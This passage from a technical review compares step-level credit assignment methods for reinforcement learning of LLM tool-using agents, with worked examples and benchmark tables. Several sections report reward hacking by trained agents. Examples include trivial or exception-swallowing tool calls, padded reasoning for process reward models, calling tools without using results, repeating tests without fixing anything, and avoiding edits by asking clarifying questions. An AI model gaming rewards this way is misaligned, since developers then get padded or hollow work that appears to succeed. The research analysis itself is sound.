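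The critic ranked pairs of actions less accurately the further they were from the end of the run, and at the greatest distances its accuracy was close to chance. A critic can be fairly accurate overall and still rank two actions wrongly, because the situations they lead to may differ in value by only a few points.

Their method, SCALE, trains the critic to make a second prediction: the probability $p_t$ that the run will succeed. Each action gets credit for the change in this probability, plus a decreasing share of later changes:

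$$\hat{A}^S_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,(p_{t+l+1} - p_{t+l})$$

The final probability in the sum is the actual result, 0 or 1. SCALE adds this credit to PPO's usual advantage.

The choice of $\lambda$ determines how much credit a repaired error gets. In the worked example, a perfect critic would predict 0.552 before the error, 0.48 after it, 0.6 after the repair and 1 at the end. The error gets a credit of −0.072 with $\lambda = 0$ and +0.448 with $\lambda = 1$, which matches the plain policy gradient. Any $\lambda$ above 0.3 gives the error positive credit in this run, although its average credit over many runs stays at −0.072.

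A real critic makes errors, so a low $\lambda$ isn't necessarily better. Later changes in the prediction add information that the critic had missed, along with luck from later in the run. On BFCL, the tool-use benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 51.8% with SCALE and 39.8% with $\lambda = 0$.

SCALE also gives the new credit less weight when the critic's predictions are poor. The weight is the product of two measures of how much the predictions improve on always predicting the average success rate. The two measures are equal when the critic's predictions are right on average, so if such a critic removes half of the squared error, the new credit gets a weight of 0.25.

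PPO scored 36.3% on BFCL, 15.5 points less than SCALE. SCALE still scored 43.3% without its success prediction, so nearly half of the gain came from other parts of the method or set-up. If success brings a reward of 1 and there is no discount, the probability of success is also the expected return. Predicting success then gives the critic another way to learn the same quantity rather than new information.

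### Looking back from the outcome

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed hindsight credit assignment in 2019. It starts from the result and asks how likely the action was, given what happened later. For a binary reward, the central quantity is the ratio

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The numerator is the same probability given that the run succeeded. In the worked example, 40% of all runs contain the error but only 34.8% of successful runs do. The ratio is 0.87, so the error makes success 13% less likely than average. Multiplying 0.87 by the value before the call, 0.552, gives the value after the error, 0.48.

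The original method trains a separate model to estimate the numerator, and can then assign credit to every available action, including those the agent did not take. In small test environments, Schubert found that this estimate fell behind as the policy changed. When given the exact probabilities, the method clearly outperformed ordinary credit assignment, so most of the difficulty came from estimating them.

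Tan and colleagues adapt the idea to language models with a method called HCAPO, which needs no separate model. After a successful run, they add the outcome to the prompt and measure the probability that the same model now assigns to each of the agent's actions. They divide this score by the average for all actions in the run, multiply by the discounted reward, standardise the result and add it to the GRPO advantage.

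HCAPO only loosely approximates the ratio. The denominator should be the policy's probability of taking that action without knowing the outcome, but HCAPO uses the other actions in the run instead. A routine, predictable action can therefore score well even if it contributed nothing.

HCAPO also sets negative hindsight credit to zero in successful runs, to avoid doing harm. An error that the agent repaired before succeeding therefore keeps its full GRPO advantage, although useful actions in the same run can get more credit.

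With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO solved 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, about the same as GiGPO. It shortened WebShop runs from about 7.8 steps under GRPO to 5.8. Suppressing useless steps may explain this, but HCAPO also discounts rewards, which favours short runs. The extra pass took 8.3% of training time. Tan and colleagues warn that small models may evaluate their past actions less precisely.

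Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show that the ratio can be simpler to compute. They assume that each action always leads to the same next state, and that the chance of success depends only on the state of the environment. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is then

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action and $\Phi$ is the chance of success from a state. This chance is also the value of the state, so the hindsight method ends up estimating the same quantity as a critic.

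To estimate each action's contribution, GraphHCA merges identical states from all the runs on a task into one graph and counts how often each action led from one state to another. It gives success a value of 1 and failure a value of 0, and computes the value of every other state as 0.95 times the average value of the states that follow it. An action's credit is the change in the logarithm of this value, standardised among the actions taken from the same state.

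Pooling uses outcomes from other runs to assign credit, so a step in a failed run can get positive credit if it led to a state from which most other runs succeeded. On ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GraphHCA reached 95.7%, compared with 71.1% for GRPO and 89.5% for GiGPO. Valuing each state by its best observed continuation instead of the average lowered GraphHCA's score to 90.1%.

Wang, An and colleagues found that an invalid action in ALFWorld lowered later success even though the household had not changed. Under the second assumption, GraphHCA treats the states before and after such an action as the same, so it can't attribute the drop in success to the error. The drop may have been smaller in GraphHCA's experiments, where the agent remembered only its two most recent steps.

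### Differences between baselines

Most of these methods have results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld, but the papers disagree about how well the baselines do:

| Method | GRPO in the same paper (%) | GiGPO in the same paper (%) | The method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECPO | 72.8 | 87.5 | 92.7 |
| SALT | 81.8 | – | 85.2 |
| GACA | 72.8 | 86.7 | 96.9 |
| SCALE | 72.8 | 86.1 | 93.4 |
| HCAPO | 72.8 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
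| GraphHCA | 71.1 | 89.5 | 95.7 |

The GACA and HCAPO papers take their baseline results from the original GiGPO experiments. The GACA paper also quotes a result of 93.3% for GiGPO in a newer version of the training software, which would cut GACA's lead from 10.2 points to 3.6. Reported results for PPO vary even more, from 54.4% in the SCALE paper to 83.5% in the SALT paper. Because results differ this much for the same algorithm, model and benchmark, the last column does not reliably rank the methods.

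The more informative comparisons change one part of a method and keep the rest fixed. ECPO's two changes, GACA's fixed mixtures and GraphHCA's two ways of valuing a state all passed such tests on ALFWorld. These results support the claim that better estimates help on that benchmark, where states often recur. None of the tests measured how often the trained agents still made errors that they later repaired.

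### Errors that the agent always repairs

A more accurate estimate of each action's contribution can't discourage an error that the agent always repairs without losing reward, because the error's true advantage is zero. New continuations sampled from just before and just after the error would succeed equally often, a perfect critic would assign the same value to both states, and the hindsight ratio would be exactly 1.

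In the worked example, the error's advantage is only −0.018 even if the repair takes one extra turn and the discount is 0.95. Some of these methods still penalize the error heavily because they divide by the standard deviation. With exact values and an error rate of 40%, GraphHCA would give the error −1.22 and the correct call +0.82, whether the discount was 0.95 or 0.999.

This penalty is better targeted than the one produced by discounting whole runs under GRPO. It applies to the error but not to the repair, because the repair starts from a different state and is compared only with other responses to the error. But it would apply equally to an extra turn spent checking a result, if the check did not improve the chance of success. As Zhu and colleagues note, without the discount their method might not penalize a detour.

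## Scoring individual steps with judges and local feedback

Developers can discourage an error that the agent always repairs by adding a signal that penalises the individual step where it occurs. The simplest such signal is a fixed penalty for each failed tool call, which a program can detect from the error message.

### A penalty for each failed call

Suppose the developer subtracts 0.1 from a run's reward for each failed call. In the earlier group of eight `gcd` attempts, GRPO then gives these advantages:

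| Type of run | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a crash | 3 | 1 | +0.85 |
| Success after a crash | 2 | 0.9 | +0.65 |
| Failure without a crash | 2 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Failure after a crash | 1 | −0.1 | −1.42 |

The penalty lowers the total credit on the faulty opening from +0.26 to about −0.13, but it also lowers the repair's advantage from +0.77 to +0.65. Subtracting the penalty only from the tokens of the failed call would leave the repair's advantage unchanged, although luck in the final result would add as much noise as before.

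The penalty also discourages tool use in general. If 30% of calls fail, a penalty of 0.1 per failed call lowers the agent's reward by an average of 0.03 per call, so a call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 3 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.5, the threshold is 15 points. An agent can therefore get a higher average reward by guessing on problems where the tool would have helped a little.

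Wang, An and colleagues rewarded the share of calls that work, which encourages agents to make trivial calls. An agent that crashes on one of two calls scores 50%, and it can raise this to 90% by making eight more calls that only print a constant. It could also write programs that catch every exception, so that a bug produces an empty result instead of an error message.

A program that runs may still be useless. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), 36.0% of a model's wrong answers came from code that ran but followed faulty logic. The paper suggests that such code can mislead a model more than code that crashes, because the model tends to accept the output without checking it, whereas an error message prompts it to revise the code.

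Ignoring failed calls can be worse than penalising them poorly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on interactions with real users. It originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer never received a negative reward for them and learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, so it edited less, and Cursor had to change the reward again.

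### Process reward models

Developers can use a process reward model to score steps that produce no error message, but the policy may then learn to produce steps that score well without helping to complete the task. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes this problem in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which learned to write nonsensical text or unnecessary reasoning steps.

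A study cited in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* identifies adding up the step scores as a main cause of the problem. In an example with invented scores, ten mediocre steps of 0.6 add up to 6, while three good steps of 0.9 add up to 2.7. The study instead defines the value of a step as the lowest score from that point on. The ten-step solution then gets 0.6 and the three-step solution gets 0.9, so padding a solution with extra steps no longer raises its value. The 2024 paper kept the sum but limited the individual scores and bounded the total.

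Other methods rely less on the scoring model's judgment. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists one that uses the model only to find the first error in a solution, then rewards the part before it and penalises the rest. Another, for programming, bases the process reward on whether the code passes when it runs.

Agents can get good scores from a step scorer by making tool calls without using the results. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this tool-call hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a search tool but guesses the answer from what it already knew.

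*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives an example from command-line tasks, where a judge checks, among other things, whether the agent repeatedly tried to fix a problem and test the fix. An agent can pass this check by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The remedy is a set of simple programs that look for repeated or empty commands and give each step −1 or 0. Because these checks never add reward, the agent can't increase its reward by adding steps.

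### Credit for turns that fed the answer

Search agents offer another source of step credit, because their answers depend on documents found in particular turns. Xie, Zheng and colleagues' method in *ECHO* (2026) uses the notes that an agent keeps when its context fills up:

1. After each turn, the agent writes a short note on what it found. The note carries the number of the turn.
2. When the context is nearly full, the agent chooses up to eight old notes to keep, and the algorithm keeps the three latest turns automatically.
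3. If the run earns a positive advantage, the algorithm gives it to the turns whose notes are in the final context, to those notes, to the choices of notes, and to everything after the last choice.
4. All other turns get zero.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that agents answer by searching a fixed collection of documents, Qwen3-32B answered 36 of the 83 test questions correctly (43.4%) with ECHO and 24 (28.9%) with GRPO. It answered 30 (36.1%) with an earlier method that summarises the history but credits every turn equally.

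Much of the gain seems to come from crediting turns differently, and not just from the notes. When Xie and colleagues kept the notes but credited all turns equally, the average on six other benchmarks or groups of benchmarks fell from 40.2% to 35.6%, compared with 33.6% for GRPO.

ECHO gives failed runs neither positive nor negative credit, so the agent learns nothing from them. It also cannot recognise errors. A faulty call gets zero credit if the agent drops the call's note, which is better than the positive credit it would get under GRPO. But if the error and its repair both come after the agent last chooses notes, they share the full advantage.

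Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, use failed runs as well. Their agent summarises its history and cites the turns that supplied critical evidence. The algorithm then looks for similar turns in other runs on the same task and multiplies the advantage of each cited turn by a weight:

| Cited turn | Weight |
|---|---|
| In a success, and at least two successes but no failures cite it | Highest |
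| In a success, and a failure also cites it | 1 |
| In any other success | Above 1 |
| In a failure, and at least two failures but no successes cite it | Usually above 1, which strengthens the penalty |
| In any other failure | 1 |

Qwen3-8B scored 40.6% on BrowseComp-Plus with this method, compared with 27.7% with GRPO and 32.1% with ECHO. Qwen3-32B scored 47.0%, compared with 33.3% with GRPO and 41.4% with ECHO.

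In one ablation, Yin and colleagues found that step credit went wrong when they removed the stronger penalty for turns that only failed runs cite. The 8B agent learned to search excessively and did not learn to commit to an answer. Its accuracy fell from 40.6% to 26.5%, slightly below plain GRPO, and the 32B agent's fell from 47.0% to 34.9%. Yin and colleagues think the 8B agent probably over-optimised for the extra credit on cited turns, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately.

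Self-Credit raises the credit of useful turns in a successful run but never lowers the credit of bad ones, so a faulty call that the agent doesn't cite keeps the run's full advantage.

### TRIAGE's four roles

*TRIAGE*, published in June 2026, does lower the credit of bad steps in successful runs. A language model acting as a judge assigns each step one of four roles, and the algorithm adds a fixed amount to GRPO's advantage for that role:

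$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,c_{\text{role}}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{GRPO}}$ is the shared advantage of run $i$, $k$ is the step, and $c_{\text{role}}$ is the constant for the step's role. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2 for ALFWorld and WebShop and 0.4 for Search-QA. The table applies the formula with $\lambda = 0.2$ to a group of eight runs with five successes, where GRPO gives each success +0.77 and each failure −1.29:

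| Role | Example | Constant | Advantage in a success | Advantage in a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Picking up the object that the task requires | 1 | +0.97 | −1.09 |
| Useful exploration | Opening a cabinet for the first time | 0.5 | +0.87 | −1.19 |
| No progress | Clicking "buy now" again after the purchase | −0.1 | +0.75 | −1.31 |
| Regression (a harmful step) | Buying the wrong product, or repeating a step that yields nothing new | −0.5 | +0.67 | −1.39 |

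The judge receives the task, the step and its result, and up to five steps on either side, but not whether the run succeeded. It has to give brief evidence for each label. After adding the constants, the algorithm subtracts the batch mean from all the advantages and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps their order.

In one run from the paper, a WebShop agent had to buy a round, navy and red furniture set of a certain size. It selected the size, shape and colour, then made four more clicks on the same options before buying the product, and clicked the colour once more afterwards. The annotators labelled these five repeated clicks as harmful. If the run came from the group in the table, GRPO would give the purchase and each repeated click +0.77. TRIAGE would give each repeated click +0.67 and the purchase +0.97.

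The harmful clicks still have a positive advantage in this run, but over many runs the outcome part averages out and the role part stays. If neither kind of click affected the outcome, the repeated click would average −0.1 and the decisive one +0.2. GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1 within a mixed group, so it would take about 22 samples of each click for the standard error of the difference to fall to 0.3, the size of the difference itself. When every run in a group succeeds, the outcome part is zero, but the agent can still learn from the role part to drop the repeated clicks.

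The paper presents the constants as a way to estimate advantages more accurately. It proves that the best correction for a role is the average gap between the true advantage and GRPO's shared one. But in the earlier worked example, GRPO's credit for the faulty first call averages −0.072 over many runs, which equals the call's true advantage. The average gap is therefore zero, so the best constant for that error is also zero.

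The paper also wrongly argues that role labels can serve as a baseline, which would leave the average update unchanged. A role label depends on the action, which a baseline must not do. TRIAGE changes what training rewards, so it can discourage a step that makes no difference to the outcome.

### Results with a 7-billion-parameter model

The researchers compared TRIAGE with other methods on Qwen2.5-7B. All scores are success rates in per cent:

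| Method | ALFWorld | Search-QA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6 | 43.3 | 70.1 |
| GRPO with twice as many updates | 83.7 | – | 73.4 |
| PPO | 81.7 | 45.3 | 71.5 |
| GiGPO | 87.8 | – | 74.3 |
| Value baseline | 85.2 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Judge that gives a single score | 84.8 | 45.9 | 72.1 |
| TRIAGE without the penalty for harmful steps | 81.4 | 46.7 | 73.1 |
| TRIAGE without the bonus for exploration | 85.8 | 47.5 | 75.5 |
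| TRIAGE | 87.5 | 48.1 | 77.2 |

TRIAGE and GiGPO score about the same on ALFWorld, and TRIAGE is probably ahead on WebShop. Each of these scores is based on ten training runs, while each Search-QA score comes from only one. GiGPO has no Search-QA score because the agent almost never sees the same documents twice, so there is nothing for the method to compare.

A TRIAGE update takes about 1.9 times as long as a GRPO update because of the judge. With twice as many updates, GRPO trains for slightly longer than TRIAGE but still scores 3.8 points lower on both benchmarks.

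The value baseline is a small critic that predicts the discounted reward from the model's internal state. It helped on ALFWorld and Search-QA but hardly on WebShop, where a repeated click leaves the page almost unchanged, so the critic predicts nearly the same value before and after. That prediction may well be accurate, since one wasted click barely lowers the chance of success. Penalising such clicks can still help if the habit leads to loops that use up the agent's steps.

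The single-score judge uses the same model as TRIAGE's judge and sees the same view of the run, but it rates each step's progress from −1 to 1 instead of naming a role. Training with this judge beat GRPO but did worse than TRIAGE on all three benchmarks. Part of TRIAGE's gain over GRPO therefore comes from having a judge at all, and the rest comes from the roles and their constants.

Removing the penalty for harmful steps lowered scores by 6.1 points on ALFWorld, 1.4 on Search-QA and 4.1 on WebShop, much more than removing the bonus for exploration did. The penalty can also be too strong. On WebShop, doubling both the penalty and $\lambda$ lowered the score to 71.8%, close to plain GRPO. TRIAGE's agents also finished in fewer steps than GRPO's, 21.9 versus 24.5 on ALFWorld and 6.8 versus 8.0 on WebShop.

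### How well the judge finds harmful steps

To check the judge, two annotators labelled 135 steps from 18 runs, half of them successful. They agreed on 88.1% of the steps, and a third person settled the rest. The table shows Qwen3-8B's F1 scores for three of the roles:

| Type of step | Number | F1 without extended reasoning | F1 with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in a success | 35 | 29.2 | 86.1 |
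| Harmful, in a failure | 20 | 81.1 | 91.9 |
| Useful exploration, in a success | 29 | 56.1 | 78.7 |
| Useful exploration, in a failure | 21 | 90.0 | 95.2 |
| Decisive, in a success | 25 | 55.6 | 65.1 |

Without extended reasoning, the judge missed or mislabelled most of the harmful steps that matter most to TRIAGE. Training with this judge did worse than plain GRPO on ALFWorld (76.8% against 79.6%) and WebShop (65.4% against 70.1%), but slightly better on Search-QA (45.0% against 43.3%). A bad judge can do harm by giving a step too much credit. In the example above, a repeated click mislabelled as decisive gets +0.97 instead of +0.67. Asking the reasoning judge for labels without evidence also lowered the scores, but they stayed above GRPO's.

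The audit's F1 of 86.1 is weak evidence that the judge would recognise a mistaken action that the agent later repaired. All 35 harmful steps in the audit were repeated inspections, movements or clicks, and they came from only three runs. Twenty of them came from one ALFWorld run, in which the agent had to put a cooled apple in a bin and examined the same fridge 15 times in a row before looking elsewhere.

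The judge also made serious mistakes on other steps. It labelled the purchase as harmful in both successful shopping runs. Its labels matched the annotators' on 17 of 30 steps across the three shopping runs and on 47 of 62 across the three ALFWorld runs.

The researchers also report that 48% of the steps in those three ALFWorld runs and 43% in the three shopping runs were harmful. They picked the runs to show a range of behaviour, so these figures are not estimates of how common harmful steps are in general.

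### Reading the environment's reply

Repeated steps are easy to spot without a judge. Huo and colleagues use only the text that the environment sends back. Their method gives an action −1 if the reply contains a phrase such as "Nothing happens" and +1 if it contains a phrase such as "You pick up". It adds a further penalty if the last few replies were all negative, and a milder one if none of them was positive. The sum $C_t$ sets a weight, which multiplies the step's discounted return:

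$$w_t = \mathrm{clip}(1 + \lambda C_t,\ w_{\min},\ w_{\max})$$

This can reverse the credit for a repaired error. In the earlier GiGPO example, the two correct actions each had a return of 0.86, the repaired error had 0.77 and the failure had 0, so the repaired error scored 0.15 above the mean. If the correct action gets a weight of 1.6 and the error 0.4, as they would with settings that did well in the paper's tests, the returns become 1.37, 1.37, 0.31 and 0, and the repaired error scores 0.45 below the mean.

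With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method reached 95.3% on ALFWorld, compared with 92.0% for HGPO, the method it builds on. Both signals seem necessary, since using only the immediate replies or only the recent history gave about 91%. Making the history penalty too strong lowered the score to 89.9%.

The comparison at 7 billion parameters is unreliable. Huo and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from other papers. Their results table also lists the same scores and standard deviations for HGPO at both model sizes, so at least one of those rows must be wrong.

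The method needs a list of good and bad phrases for each environment. A positive reply also doesn't prove that an action was useful, since opening an irrelevant drawer gets one too. The average weight rose to about 1.4 or 1.5 during training. Huo and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more effective actions, but it could also reflect more actions that merely produce positive replies. If the only reward comes at the end, the weights don't change a failed run's own returns, because any weight times zero is zero.

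### Penalties fitted to outcomes

TRIAGE uses the same penalty for every harmful step. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, instead estimate from the outcomes how much each type of error matters:

1. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol reads runs and lists the errors, with the step and an exact quote from it. A program rejects any entry whose quote doesn't appear in that step.
2. The researchers train the agent's own model to write such diagnoses. From then on, the model diagnoses its own runs.
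3. A regression compares successful and failed runs on the same task and estimates how strongly each type of error goes with failure. This gives each type a price between 0 and 1. Types that don't go with failure cost nothing.
4. The algorithm multiplies each type's price by its number of errors per step and adds up the results. This sets the run's total penalty, which it divides among the faulty steps according to their prices.

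Suppose a ten-step run contains two errors with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 0.5. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/10 = 0.25. If the penalty strength is 0.4, the total penalty is 0.1, and the three steps lose 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02. A cap keeps the total penalty below the difference in reward between success and failure. The policy gradient does not train the diagnoses, so the model can't directly learn to avoid penalties by reporting fewer errors.

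With Qwen3-4B, FAULT solved 91.0% of ALFWorld tasks. Starting from the same model trained on diagnoses, GiGPO solved 80.6% and GRPO 71.6%. Without the training on diagnoses, GRPO solved only 49.3%. On Search-QA, where runs last at most four steps, FAULT scored 43.8%, slightly below the 45.7% that GRPO scored from the same starting model.

Much of FAULT's benefit on ALFWorld may come from groups in which every run has the same outcome. GRPO could learn from 41% of groups, while FAULT could learn from 95% because runs with equal rewards can still contain different errors. FAULT penalised about 62% of successful runs.

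FAULT is better at identifying what went wrong than at locating the step where it happened. For 300 failed runs, Zhu and colleagues asked a separate judge to mark the earliest step whose correction would most likely have made the run succeed. FAULT gave its largest penalty to that step in 82 runs, compared with 21 for GiGPO. Before reinforcement learning, the model located the main error to within two steps only 48% of the time, below the researchers' target of 60%. Several of the ablations differ in more than one setting, so they don't show which part of the method produced the gain.

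FAULT ties its penalties to outcomes, which limits the errors it can discourage. If the agent always repaired one type of error without affecting the outcome, that type would be about as common in failures as in successes, and its penalty would be close to zero. FAULT would penalise a repaired error only if its type often leads to failure.

### Original errors and their consequences

One mistake can make several later steps look wrong. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks an agent to order item A and pay with a gift card. The agent selects item B, checks B's stock, keeps using B after the tool's reply reveals the mismatch, switches back to A and finally pays by credit card.

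Their method, which is also abbreviated ECHO but has nothing to do with Xie and colleagues' notes, divides the blame as follows:

| Step | Type | Credit for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Selects B | New error | Penalty, including half of the shared cost of the wrong item |
| Checks B's stock | Inherited consequence | None |
| Keeps using B | Missed correction | Penalty, including the other half |
| Switches back to A | Successful correction | Limited bonus |
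| Pays by credit card | New error | Separate penalty |

A judge model first reads the whole run and proposes which steps were errors or repairs. It then assesses up to eight steps using only what the agent could see at the time, so it doesn't penalize the agent for lacking information that appeared later. The algorithm adds the resulting credit to the usual outcome advantage.

Without a limit on the repair bonus, an agent could earn credit by making a mistake and then fixing it. The method therefore caps the bonus for repairing the agent's own error at a set fraction of the penalty for that error. If the penalty is 0.1 and the fraction is one half, the error and its repair together score at most −0.05. The cap doesn't apply when the agent repairs a failure it didn't cause, such as a broken service. Because the original error keeps its penalty after a repair, the method can discourage even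 errors that the agent always fixes.

With Qwen3-8B, the method scored 40.56% on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. This was 9.51 points higher than training on the final reward alone and 2.77 points higher than penalising only the first error in each run. However, simpler schemes did better in some areas, with penalising every error working best on airline tasks and penalising only the first working best on telecom tasks.

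In the ablations, scores fell most when Diao and colleagues let the judge assess steps using information the agent couldn't see. Scores fell least when they removed the limit on repair bonuses, so exploiting those bonuses may not have been a large problem in these experiments.

The method depends heavily on its judge, so Diao and colleagues use human annotations to estimate the judge's error rate on each kind of case and discard the kinds it judges too unreliably. A judge's skill with tools is a poor predictor of how well it will judge. Of the five judges tested, Kimi-K2.6 Thinking produced the best agent, which scored 1.24 points higher than the one trained with Qwen3.5-122B, although the Qwen model scored higher on a tool-use benchmark.

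## Whether outcome rewards alone are enough

Judges, critics and restarts all take extra resources and can fail in new ways. Developers could do without them if GRPO's failures had simpler causes. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier agents had weak results because they made too few attempts at each task and because updates narrowed their behaviour. Their training recipe, CANOPY, published in September 2026, addresses both problems without estimating what single actions contributed, and still gives every token in a run the same advantage.

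### More attempts and steadier updates

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successful and failed runs, and larger groups are more likely to contain both. At a success rate of 5%, the chance that a group is mixed in this way rises from 34% with eight runs to 81% with 32. Lucky runs also matter less in larger groups, because the share of mixed groups with only one success falls from 83% to 40%.

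Pu and colleagues choose the group size from a pilot run. If $p$ is the success rate on the hardest tasks and $\tau$ the desired chance of a mixed group, the size should be at least about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If the policy succeeds on 5% of attempts at a task, a group needs about 31 attempts to have an 80% chance of containing at least one success. Some earlier work on AppWorld dropped the hardest tasks because they seemed to harm training. CANOPY keeps them, on the theory that they seemed harmful only because small groups rarely contained a success. Late in training, when the policy solves the easier tasks nearly every time, most of the remaining groups with both successes and failures come from the hardest tasks.

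The other half of the recipe limits drift:

- The algorithm uses each batch of runs for a single update, so the policy always learns from its own current behaviour and clipping never comes into play.
- A small KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, so that its attempts stay varied.
- The loss averages over all tokens in the batch, which gives long runs with errors and repairs their full weight.
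- A run earns 1 only if it passes every test, with no partial credit.

CANOPY also removes a run from its group if the server broke down through no fault of the agent, because GRPO would otherwise count the breakdown as the agent's failure. This routine engineering may matter as much as the algorithm. Similar training runs levelled off near 47% on AppWorld before the researchers stabilised their servers, and comparable recipes reached 73% to 74% afterwards.

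### CANOPY's results

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks with a limit of 50 turns. The benchmark has a standard test set and a harder one that includes apps absent from training.

| Version | Turn limit in the test | Standard tasks (%) | Harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, average of four attempts | 100 | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| CANOPY, average of four attempts | 50 | 79.5 | 54.6 |
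| CANOPY, average of four attempts | 100 | 83.2 | 66.1 |
| CANOPY, one attempt for the public leaderboard | 100 | 86.9 | 67.6 |

CANOPY's scores in the last row put it at the top of the leaderboard in February 2026. They are well above the 66.2% and 36.8% that SALT reached by averaging credit over matching steps. But SALT started from an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, so the gap does not show that large groups work better than finer credit. An agent that started from the same model as CANOPY, Qwen3-14B, and learned by imitating generated examples scored 75.2% and 58.5%.

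The approach also worked for software repair, raising Qwen3.5-9B from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix a real code repository and pass its tests. A larger limit on turns and text raised this to 50.2%. The 5,639 training tasks came from repositories that do not appear in the test. A run that produced no testable patch got −0.2 instead of 0, so the reward here was not purely binary, and GRPO could learn from some groups in which every run failed.

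To see which parts of the recipe mattered, Pu and colleagues changed one setting at a time and retrained the AppWorld agent:

| Change | Standard tasks, 50 turns (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | – |
| Partial credit for each test passed | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Loss averaged within each run first | 74.1 | −5.4 |
| Hardest tasks dropped | 73.5 | −6.0 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5 | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1 | −16.4 |
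| Two updates per batch, each on half of it | 62.1 | −17.4 |

Each row comes from one training run. If such runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, as TRIAGE's did, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. On that assumption, the last two effects are far too large to be chance, the middle three are probably real, and the effect of partial credit is too small to distinguish from zero.

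The two largest effects are also the hardest to interpret. The version with groups of eight trained on a quarter as many runs in total, and Pu and colleagues call a comparison with equal sampling the most important check they did not make. The formula for mixed groups suggests that this check could be informative. At a success rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of four groups of eight is mixed is 81%, the same as for a single group of 32. On a hard task, the total number of attempts therefore determines whether there is anything to learn from. A single large group could still help by giving a steadier baseline.

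Splitting the batch doubled the number of updates and halved the number of runs used for each. The policy changed so little between the two updates that clipping affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens, so outdated runs may not be the main reason for the 17.4-point loss.

The main training run produced 259,200 attempts and took 42 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 2,690 GPU-hours. Some of those attempts were probably unnecessary, since a task that the agent always solves doesn't need 32. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) uses fewer, with 16 attempts for tasks that recently failed every time, eight for tasks with mixed results and five for tasks that always succeeded. Of 112 tasks that had failed all four initial trials, 70 produced both successes and failures in the first pass. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) treats dividing a fixed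 number of runs among questions as an optimisation problem.

More sampling does not help everywhere. Qian and colleagues gained almost nothing from it on maths problems, and Kang and colleagues gained little on image questions. Jung and colleagues found that extra runs raised a 2-billion-parameter agent's score on Search-QA from 35.6% to 37.8% but lowered it on WebShop from 42.5% to 39.0%. This is a weak test of CANOPY's claim because they added only enough runs to match the extra sampling their own method uses. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, that was only 2% to 17% more generated text, whereas CANOPY's groups are four times the usual size.

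### Errors inside CANOPY's runs

CANOPY shows that a shared advantage can train a strong agent on tasks of about 40 turns. Pu and colleagues do not report how many tool calls failed or how often the agent fixed them, so it is unclear whether the agent also learned to make fewer mistakes.

Larger groups should help with errors that sometimes cause failure. In the earlier worked example, about four groups of 32 supply as many samples of the error as 15 groups of eight. Larger groups do not help with errors that the agent always repairs, because the true effect of those errors on success is zero. By the end of training, the average reward on the 90 tasks was above 0.99. Nearly every group then contained only successes, and the outcome reward provided no training signal against any errors that remained in those groups.

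The success rate on the harder tasks rose by 11.5 points when the test allowed 100 turns instead of 50, along with more text and less random sampling. Many runs had probably been on the way to success when they ran out of turns or text. Those runs may have used some turns on avoidable errors and others on necessary work, but we can't tell from success rates how many went to each.

The experiments also don't test CANOPY combined with finer credit. Zhang notes that no paper has systematically tested whether a fixed amount of compute is better used for more runs with crude credit or fewer runs with precise credit, and guesses that precise credit becomes the better choice as runs get longer. Chen and colleagues likewise see a shift towards step-level signals in research on long tasks. CANOPY shows that long tasks don't always require these signals, but it doesn't rule out that they would help.

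### Outcome and process supervision in theory

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much information a learner loses if it sees only the final result. It compares two learners that receive the same recorded runs. One sees a reward for every step, and the other sees only the total.

The second learner can try to recover the missing step rewards by searching a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose summed step rewards best match the observed totals. It can then use any training method that requires step rewards.

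Errors on individual steps can cancel. If the learner overrates one step by 0.3 and underrates the next by 0.3, the total is still right. The proof relies on many runs passing through the same situation. Because these runs arrive and leave by different routes, errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

The resulting bound is

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

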